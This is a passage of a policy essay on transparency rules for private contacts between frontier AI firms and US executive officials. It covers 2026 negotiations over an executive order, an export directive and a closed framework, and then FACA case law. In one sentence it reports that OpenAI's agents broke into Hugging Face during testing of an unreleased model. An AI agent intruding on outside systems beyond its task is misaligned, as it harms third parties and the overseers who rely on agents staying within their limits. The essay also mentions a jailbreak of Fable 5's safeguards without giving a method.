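# Transparency rules for private contacts between frontier AI firms and executive officials

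## Private contacts, and what it would mean for a disclosure rule to constrain them

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People from these firms regularly talk with presidents, ministers, White House aides and agency staff about how governments should treat those models. Much of this happens through private contacts: meetings, calls, messages and exchanges of drafts that the public cannot attend or read. These contacts are not illegal in themselves, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines lobbying as the transfer of information in private between interest groups and politicians, their staffs and agents.

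Disclosure rules are the laws, regulations and policies that require some fact about a private contact to be made public. A rule may only record contacts, so that a journalist or historian can look them up. Its supporters usually hope that publicity will also constrain influence by changing who gets access, what they ask for or what officials decide. A rule that only records contacts is easily mistaken for one that constrains influence, because it still produces a large number of documents.

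### What each side wants from the other

Firms care a lot about release rules, since a model earns little until customers can use it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments on June 2, 2026 to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under that framework, a firm can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help choose those partners. Export controls can affect firms more severely. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models. Five senators later objected that the department and the company had spent eighteen days negotiating a resolution "outside of public view" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

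The government is also a customer. Anthropic held a $200 million deal with the Defense Department, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic later went to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, as IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reported.

The firms disagree about state law. OpenAI favors what its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), calls reverse federalism in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states pass similar safety laws, which then become the basis of a national standard. Anthropic (2026) wants Congress to leave state law alone unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Google wants an industry-backed auditing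 body under federal supervision, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models whose weights anyone can download. These are the positions the firms have chosen to publish. Anthropic also wants the incident reports that developers send to government to be exempt from public records laws, which bears directly on disclosure.

Officials also depend on the firms for access to unreleased models and for warnings about security risks. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that US and UK researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities when OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access to such models. The Trump administration's work on AI security sped up in April 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding computer vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House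 AI safety meeting* (2026). There is good reason to keep some of these communications secret, since a description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. A rule that required firms and officials to publish everything would probably stop the warnings, but exempting anything that touches on security would exempt most of frontier AI policy.

### How the contacts happen

A phone call leaves the fewest records, perhaps an entry in a call log and any notes the official takes. A one-to-one meeting usually leaves a calendar entry and, at the White House, a Secret Service record of who visited whom.

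Group briefings involve several firms, so news of them tends to leak. According to 高, anonymous sources revealed the White House briefing of August 4, 2026 before it took place, though officials gave the details of the voluntary framework only to the companies that attended. Some group meetings also produce a public document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point commitment that six companies signed after a roundtable with Trump in September 2026.

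Exchanges of draft text probably matter more than any of these, because a firm's wording can pass into a government document without outsiders knowing its source. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the firms, and such negotiations tend to involve exchanging drafts. Finally, a firm's executive can become a government adviser, as when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company joined a Department of Homeland Security board on AI safety in 2024. Such an adviser has standing access, and outsiders may struggle to tell the firm's view from the government's own deliberation.

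### The president's staff and the agencies

Most US rules depend on which official the firm talked to. Agencies such as the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency exercise their own legal powers. The Executive Office of the President is a set of offices around the president. At its center is a small group of close aides, such as the chief of staff, whose job is to advise the president.

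The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to listed exemptions. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that it does not cover the president's immediate personal staff or any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the president. Offices near the president that have their own authority still count as agencies. These include the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises spending and regulation, but not the National Security Council. The Presidential Records Act governs the records of the president's own staff and keeps them closed to public requests until at least five years after the president leaves office. The president also does not count as an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge agency decisions in court.

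Under Executive Order 14409, the distinction matters little to the people doing the work. The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security lead the framework, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. Suppose a firm emails the same proposal to Homeland Security and to the chief of staff. A journalist can request the first copy immediately, though the agency may withhold it. The second will stay closed to the public until 2034 at the earliest. A firm that prefers privacy therefore has a reason to write only to the chief of staff.

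No single US rule covers every contact. The main families, with their foreign counterparts, are these:

- The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires groups with outside members that advise federal officials to have a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings.
- FOIA opens agency records on request, and some presidents have chosen to publish the White House visitor logs.
- Ex parte rules require a public note when someone talks privately to a decision-maker about a pending matter.
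- Published meeting logs list outside meetings about draft regulations, above all those held by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations.
- The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports.
- Registers in Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom list certain meetings between officials and outside interests.

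Almost no American disclosure rule covers a phone call from a chief executive to the chief of staff about a voluntary framework, because the call involves no committee, agency record, pending regulation or draft rule at OIRA. At most, the topic appears in a quarterly lobbying report.

### What a rule can reveal, and when

In a hypothetical case, a firm's policy chief sends an official a new definition of which models the government should review, then calls to argue for it. A rule could require disclosure of the fact that the contact took place, who took part, the subject ("frontier model review"), the documents (here, the definition), or the positions taken (here, that the firm wanted fewer models covered). Outsiders would learn more at each level, but most existing rules stop at the subject. OIRA's log shows meetings and phone calls, but the Society of Environmental Journalists found that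 what lobbyists and officials say to each other stays largely secret.

*The Case for Lobbying Transparency* (Zerbini, 2026) presents a mathematical model that suggests disclosing more about lobbying does not always help voters. In the model, a politician chooses between two policies, one of which is more often the right choice. Competent politicians know which is right in a given case, and incompetent ones have to guess. Picking the usually-right policy makes a politician look competent, so an incompetent politician whom nobody lobbies picks it too often. A lobby that wants the other policy pulls an incompetent politician the opposite way. Voters who know that lobbying happened can correct for it by re-electing the politician only if the lobby lost. Voters who know that it did not happen can be more forgiving of the policy that is less often right. Voters who don't know must apply one standard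 to both situations and will get one of them wrong. Publishing the lobby's report adds nothing, because voters who knew about the lobbying were already using the right standard. If lobbies want different policies, voters also need to know which one lobbied the politician. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) reaches a compatible result by different reasoning, finding that biased lobbyists give politicians more information when their preferences are public.

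So theory gives a respectable case for a register that lists only who met whom. But Zerbini's voters just need to judge a politician at the next election, while a rival company or civil society group needs to read the firm's definition to rebut it before officials adopt it.

The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. A rule can require disclosure before a decision, after it, or only when someone asks. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) compares firms that met privately with the Federal Reserve and firms that sent public comments as it wrote rules under the Dodd–Frank financial reform law. In the hours after proposed rules came out, the firms that had met with the Federal Reserve beforehand gained tens of billions of dollars in market value beyond what their usual price movements predicted. The gains were smaller but still present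 when these firms were compared with their closest competitors that had not met. Commenters did no better than their closest competitors when the final rules appeared. Libgober's explanation is that meetings reach senior officials before a proposal has narrowed most of their choices, while comments arrive afterward. Libgober calls the causal reading only plausible, since the firms with the most at stake may also be the ones that ask for meetings. Still, disclosure that begins with the published proposal probably comes too late for much of what matters. The voluntary framework for AI models had no public proposal stage.

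### Five tests of constraint

Whether a rule has constrained influence or only recorded it is a question about evidence, and five kinds of evidence bear on it.

1. Contacts fall, move or change in kind. This is the easiest effect to see and the easiest to misread, since a shorter log may only mean that people have switched to the phone. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) looked at former congressional officials who joined US lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when they arrived, mostly from new clients, which suggests that some valuable work goes on where the LDA does not reach.

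2. Absent parties learn in time to answer. In 2011 OIRA's log showed industry leaders meeting senior officials before President Obama withdrew a planned ozone standard, and the Society of Environmental Journalists pointed out that a reporter who had checked it might have seen the decision coming. Few do check. LSE (2015) noted that hundreds of groups had lobbied OIRA about health insurance regulations while press accounts barely mentioned it.

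3. A court or regulator undoes or punishes something. Without a penalty, officials and firms can ignore a rule at no cost. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an outsider unhappy with how officials designed the framework would have to find some other law to sue under.

4. The text of the decision changes. Researchers can compare drafts with final versions and see whose requests went in. *Participatory Inequality* (2024) did this with more than 260,000 comments on Dodd–Frank rules and found that wealthier organizations had more success in shifting the text. For a disclosure rule, the evidence to look for is a text that moves away from what the firms with access wanted once the contact becomes public.

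5. Firms with access gain less from it. The study *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examined share prices around a 2007 law that made lobbying reports quarterly and searchable. Among firms that lobbied, those that spent the most relative to their size lost the most value. But lobbying firms as a group did no worse than others after statistical controls, and the same law restricted gifts and made former officials wait longer before lobbying, so disclosure can claim only part of the credit.

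By itself, a fall in logged contacts is weak evidence that a disclosure rule constrains private contacts. Changes in policy texts and smaller gains to firms from those contacts are much stronger evidence, though either is hard to attribute to the rule.

### The measurement problem

All of this evidence has a selection bias. Researchers can study influence only where they can see the contacts, so they find the most evidence of it in the most open offices.

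Imagine two agencies that each make 1,000 decisions affecting AI firms. In both, a firm talks privately with officials before 400 of those decisions. One agency publishes a log of every contact, and the publicity makes its officials somewhat more cautious. The other publishes nothing, but leaks reveal ten of its meetings.

| | Agency with a log | Agency without a log |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for the firm, after private contact | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
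| Decisions for the firm, no contact | 240 of 600 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Real effect of contact | 10 points | 20 points |
| Contacts a researcher can see | 400 | 10 |
| Gap the researcher finds | 10 points | 12 points (6 of 10 against 474 of 990) |

At the first agency, the researcher has enough cases to publish a solid finding that private meetings help firms. At the second, ten cases are too few to rule out chance. The researcher also underestimates the effect there, because the group recorded as having no meetings includes 390 hidden ones. Readers of the published research would conclude that the first, open agency has an influence problem and the second, closed one may not, even though private contact helps firms twice as much at the closed one.

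Brown and Huang (2017), in *All the President's Friends*, matched names in the Obama administration's White House visitor logs with executives of large listed companies. Share prices rose around visits that took place but did not rise significantly around cancelled visits. In the later version of the paper, Brown and Huang counted 2,401 meetings from 2009 to 2015. The companies' shares gained about 0.38 percent more than expected over a 12-day window, and the companies afterwards won more government contracts than similar firms without access. The Trump administration closed the logs in April 2017, which made a matching study of its own visitors impossible, as Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price* observed. There is therefore good evidence that companies benefited from access to Obama's White House and no evidence of the same kind for the first Trump White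 House, but this difference doesn't show which was easier to influence.

Gaps in the reporting forms have the same effect on a smaller scale. US lobbying reports do not name the legislators a lobbyist contacted, so scholars who study targeting have to rely on surveys or infer targets from spending, as de Figueiredo and Richter point out. Comparing one office before and after a change in its disclosure rule avoids some of this problem, as long as the evidence comes from sources other than the contact log, such as share prices, court files or successive drafts.

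Even share prices need careful interpretation. Brown and Huang also found that companies' shares rose when the White House released the logs, especially for visits the press had not covered. Investors may only have been learning of a benefit the company had already secured. But the log may also have advertised the company's access, in which case publishing it made the visit more valuable.

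## How AI firms and the White House negotiated frontier AI policy in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the talks between frontier AI firms and the White House in 2026 comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters and from the firms' own announcements. The government's main public documents were an executive order and a press release about a cybersecurity program. The government did not publish the directive it sent to Anthropic in June or the framework it agreed on with the firms in August.

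### The order Trump did not sign on May 21

The order grew out of concern over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from general release in April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a June 30 company post, describes ten weeks of close work with the government as officials developed their approach. Anthropic dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, national security agencies and two White House offices: the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It published this list four weeks after Trump signed the order.

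Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording of the executive order and briefed leading AI companies on it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the order would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. The draft leaked to US media. Pigman (2026), in the AFP article *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, wrote that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and relayed reports that tech companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. Pigman does not name the companies, so a firm may have backed the order while arguing for a much shorter review.

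Trump invited technology executives to the White House for the signing on Thursday, May 21, and some were already traveling when he postponed it. In his only explanation on the record, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The other explanations involve phone calls. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down in late March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency but still attended official briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to Pigman, Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks began raising concerns the night before the ceremony, then called the president on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff. He reportedly worried that a later administration could make the voluntary review mandatory.

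The Washington Post added Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to the list of callers. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* also reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's account false, writing that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what the order contained. Meta said Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterward. A log of the president's calls would probably settle the dispute, which is about the order of events over perhaps twelve hours.

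A log of the calls would not show whether they changed Trump's mind. Unnamed people told Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Axios' source said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Both accounts could be true, since Trump would have been easier to persuade if he already disliked the order. People close to a lobbying effort also have reason to exaggerate its success. There were other disputes over the draft that week. Commerce wanted to keep its lead on testing models while the intelligence agencies competed for the role, and an industry source questioned why the Treasury should be in charge of finding security flaws.

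### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft Politico had published on May 22.

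However, the reported 90 days had become 30 in the signed order. Thirty is between the draft's number and the 14 that companies reportedly wanted, which is consistent with a compromise, but an official could equally have chosen it without any firm asking. The end point of the period may also have changed. Pigman described the 90 days as running up to a model's public release, while the signed order counts back from its release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier. The draft may have used the same end point as the order, with press summaries blurring the distinction.

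Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", and developers can ask for a determination while a model is still in development. The section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's client alert, puts the resulting deadlines at July 2 for a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities and August 1 for the framework.

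The order directed officials to design that framework "with AI developers" but gave no similar role to outside researchers, customers or the public. It did not require anyone to publish the framework.

### The June 12 directive to Anthropic

On June 9, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

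Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cited people familiar with Amazon who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account makes the contact look almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described a more deliberate effort, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name these companies, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's competitors were among them. Amazon said that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

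The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take both models down, with no detail about the threat. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

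The public learned of the directive from the press and from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted days later that the government had still not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. Such letters are normally secret, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors to China. The directive's breadth was new, however, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had long told industry that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeds the government's powers.

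Herrera and Nolan present Jassy's call as the trigger for the directive, and the sequence is suggestive. But they also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. By then Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, won approval for it, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios another reason, that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Outsiders can't reliably rank these explanations without the notes of those conversations.

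The substance is easier to check, though the evidence comes from Anthropic, an interested party. The company reported that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents.

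Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. That day Anthropic announced a set of commitments: earlier government access to models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, staff teams for shared research and a "significant" allocation of computing power. It described them as partly a continuation of existing work and partly new proposals. Only the correspondence could show whether officials asked for any of them before lifting the controls.

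### OpenAI's staggered release

While Anthropic's models were offline, other firms kept talking to the president. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump and several cabinet members had a working lunch with world leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory at the G7 summit in France on June 17. Photographers recorded the lunch, and reporters could describe the seating, with OpenAI's Sam Altman next to Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei across the table.

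A much less visible contact followed eight days later. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the same two White House offices that had worked with Anthropic on the order asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The request became public through one unnamed source and a memo from Altman to OpenAI's staff, which The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported earlier that day. OpenAI agreed but said a staggered release was not its preferred method.

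The two sides later disagreed about what kind of contact it had been. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted its restrictions. A White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" or any other clearance, saying none was necessary. That is formally correct, since the June order rules out preclearance. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and a person familiar with that episode had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." The wording of the request would help show how voluntary it was.

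### GOLD EAGLE

The clearinghouse was the most openly announced of the year's joint projects. Its job is to collect reports of software vulnerabilities, confirm them and get patches to the organizations that need them first. Mayer Brown (2026) dated the launch to July 14. The White House (2026) named the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War as the agencies involved and quoted their secretaries. It credited "industry partners", open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies with helping to build the system, but did not identify any of them.

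Anthropic had already said in its June 30 post that it would take part in the clearinghouse. The participants' names matter because a member may learn of a flaw before its competitors do and may have a say in which flaws the government treats as urgent. Keeping unpatched flaws secret does not obviously require keeping the member list secret, and the clearinghouse announcement gave no separate reason for omitting the names.

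### The framework and its red lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the voluntary framework before the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Axios' later *Scoop* on the lack of incident reporting added that industry had sent back red lines, meaning a copy marked with proposed changes. Comparing that copy with the final text would show which requests were adopted, but neither document is public. A lawsuit now seeks the framework's text.

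On Monday, August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the deadline but declined to describe it. The next day, staff went through it with invited companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so everything published about its terms relies on what they remembered and chose to share.

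Axios' *Scoop* gave the fullest account of the framework's contents. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Nolan had a separate source for the missing definitions, so that part of the account is better supported than the rest. During the review of up to 30 days, the firm keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible.

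The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. Executive Order 14409 made no such distinction, so the exclusion must have been added during the two months of drafting. It suits the position that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have taken in public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Lutnick and Trump the week before the briefing. The reports do not establish that this meeting led to the exclusion. The first draft may already have left out open models, and officials may have had their own reasons, such as the difficulty of reviewing a model that anyone can copy.

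Firms disagree about who gains from the exclusion of open models. Some of Nolan's sources thought it spared smaller developers a regulatory hurdle, while others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. Interest in such a process had risen after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing of an unreleased model. Marked-up drafts could also show whether an earlier version included such a process and whether a firm asked officials to remove it. Asked about the gap, a White House official said only that work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing.

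The administration has said little about why it kept the document private. The June order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold for coverage depends on that process, so there is a stated legal basis for withholding those parts. The order does not classify the framework itself, but the official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to the world merely because it was unclassified. This explains why the White House thinks it may withhold the text, but not why it wants to. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Officials had meanwhile told the invited firms that they planned a public event to promote the framework later that month.

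Companies outside the talks complained that a firm that doesn't know the terms may not volunteer for the review, which would undermine the framework's purpose. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules for the whole market. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stricter rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The two usually want opposite things from AI policy, so their agreement carries some weight. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led body, argued that an agency the public can see and question should do the work.

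### The September meetings

On September 29 the White House held a lunch on AI with Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) published a list of 31 people who had accepted. They included the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and David Sacks. Vice President JD Vance, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were to attend for the government. Isenstadt and Curi expected few specifics on regulation. Researchers rarely get a list this complete for a private event at the White House. But Axios published it before the lunch, so it is evidence of who planned to attend, not of what they asked for. It also doesn't show who wrote the four-point commitment that came out of that month's roundtable with Trump.

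Amodei also met the president separately on September 28, a day after news of a dinner invitation reached the press. His company had spent part of June under an export ban and was still fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk in court, so this meeting may have mattered more to it than the lunch. The lunch's guest list gives no information about the meeting.

### The cryptography notice

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

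The discovery had some outside confirmation. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, considered it new and valid. Three days before the joint statement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

It is less clear what the government asked for in return. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against models helping to develop attacks, but no pause. The companies may have refused the request, accepted part of it or still been discussing it.

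The case for secrecy is strong here because even a bare log entry at the time, showing that two AI firms had contacted the agency about cryptography, could have alerted attackers that there was something to look for. Since the firms made their own announcement, that is a much weaker reason for withholding the date of the notice, which officials received it, and any request they made about research. None of these details would help anyone break a cipher.

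## The Federal Advisory Committee Act: which groups must meet in public

Congress passed FACA in 1972, after two decades of weaker attempts to control the groups of outsiders who advise federal officials. The Supreme Court's *Public Citizen v. United States Department of Justice* (1989) recounts that history. In 1950 the Justice Department issued guidelines because it feared such groups could help industry leaders collude with the government's approval, but agencies often ignored the guidelines. President Kennedy put similar rules into an executive order in 1962, but a House report later found that agencies rarely applied the order to committees they used but had not formed. By 1972, estimates of the number of committees ranged from 1,800 to 3,200. Congress wanted to reduce that number and let the public know what the remaining committees were doing.

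### What a committee must do

The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), defines an advisory committee as any committee, board, panel, task force "or other similar group," including subgroups, that meets two conditions. A statute, the president or an agency must have established it, or the president or an agency must "utilize" it. Its purpose must be to obtain advice or recommendations for federal officials. The definition excludes groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

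A committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter, which states its objectives, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. If neither a statute nor the president has authorized the committee, the agency head must first consult the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees, and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Most committees expire after two years unless an official renews them.

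A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and neither a special interest nor the official who appoints the members may inappropriately influence its advice. A panel made up only of AI executives would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. In 2010 President Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists, but a chief executive who was not registered as one could still serve.

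The committee must announce each meeting in advance, and the public may attend and, under reasonable rules, speak or file a statement. Detailed minutes must record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. Anyone can also inspect the papers the committee received or wrote, except those exempt under FOIA. Few disclosure rules give access to the documents themselves, or give it early enough for a rival to respond.

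The president or the agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons based on the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. These exemptions cover classified information, trade secrets, and discussions whose early release would seriously frustrate a planned agency action, among other things. There is no general exemption for candid deliberation, as the American Bar Association complained to the Supreme Court in 1989. Discussions of frontier AI would often involve classified information or trade secrets. But a committee that closes its meetings must still have a charter, give public notice, keep minutes, and publish a summary of its work at least once a year.

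A federal officer or employee must approve every meeting and attend or chair it, and can end it at any time. That person also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees. FACA lets outsiders follow the discussion and gives them a chance to speak, but the government controls the subject, and only officials may decide what to do with the advice. The Act comes closest to connecting the advice with the decision when a presidential committee issues a public report, because the president must then tell Congress within a year what action he proposes or why he proposes none.

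### "Utilized": the bar association case

Almost everything above depends on whether a group counts as an advisory committee, and the courts have read that definition narrowly.

Since 1952, presidents had asked a 14-member committee of the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, to rate potential federal judges in confidence. In 1986 the Washington Legal Foundation sued after the committee refused to give it the names of candidates, its reports and its minutes. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, joined the suit. Both groups accepted that the government had not established the committee, so the case depended on whether the Justice Department "utilized" it.

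The government plainly did "utilize" the bar association's committee in the ordinary sense of the word. But Justice Brennan, writing for five justices, called "utilize" a "woolly verb" and refused to read it literally. Otherwise, a president who asked the NAACP for its views on appointments, or consulted his own party about his cabinet, would need a charter, a supervising federal official and minutes. Kennedy's 1962 order had covered outside groups only while an agency used them "in the same manner" as a committee it had formed itself, and Congress had added "or utilized" late and without much explanation. Brennan concluded that the phrase covered little beyond groups that quasi-public bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences, set up for the government. The bar association's committee had private origins and no federal money, and officials did not manage it.

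Brennan thought the question was close. He rejected the other reading because it might have been unconstitutional, given the president's constitutional power to nominate judges.

Justice Kennedy, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the committee fell squarely within both the statute and the General Services Administration's regulation, which covered any outside group that officials adopted as a "preferred source" of advice. He would have held that applying FACA to judicial nominations was unconstitutional because the Constitution explicitly gives the president the power to nominate judges. His approach would have kept the definition broad and exempted one presidential power, while the majority narrowed the definition for every agency and every subject. Congress narrowed it again in 1997 by excluding committees created by the National Academy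 of Sciences, which had been the Court's main example of "utilized" groups.

The plaintiffs did win a lasting holding from the Court that being refused information FACA would make public is enough of an injury to sue over.

### Advice from a group: the health care case

In January 1993 President Clinton put his wife, Hillary Clinton, in charge of a task force on health care reform whose other members were cabinet secretaries and senior officials. It was supported by a working group of about 300 permanent federal employees and 40 temporary ones, and an unknown number of outside consultants also attended. The task force held one public hearing and then met at least 20 times in private. Groups representing doctors and health care consumers sued, arguing that the task force had to meet in public because Hillary Clinton was a private citizen.

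Silberman (1993), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton*, found it hard to decide whether the president's wife counted as a full-time official, and harder to decide the constitutional question behind it. The court avoided the constitutional question by treating her as the equivalent of a full-time official, relying on a law that lets White House staff assist her when she assists the president. A concurring judge objected that she met no legal definition of a federal officer or employee.

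Silberman argued that a group advising the president directly needs confidentiality whatever the topic, while Kennedy relied on the president's explicit power to nominate judges. The difference matters for AI policy because the Constitution does not mention the release of AI models, so a president could not claim an explicit power over the subject. Silberman's argument would protect a group of executives reporting to the president, but would do much less for one reporting to the Commerce Department.

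The working group raised a different problem, and the court's answer is still the main test for distinguishing a committee from a series of conversations. FACA applies when officials ask people for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The group must, in large measure, have an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, but it need not reach a consensus. Silberman reasoned in part that a committee lends its prestige to the policy it recommends in a way that separate advisers do not. The court also held that a "consultant" who regularly attends and takes a full part counts as a member. It sent the case back to the trial judge to determine what the working group had actually been.

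### Votes and vetoes: the energy case

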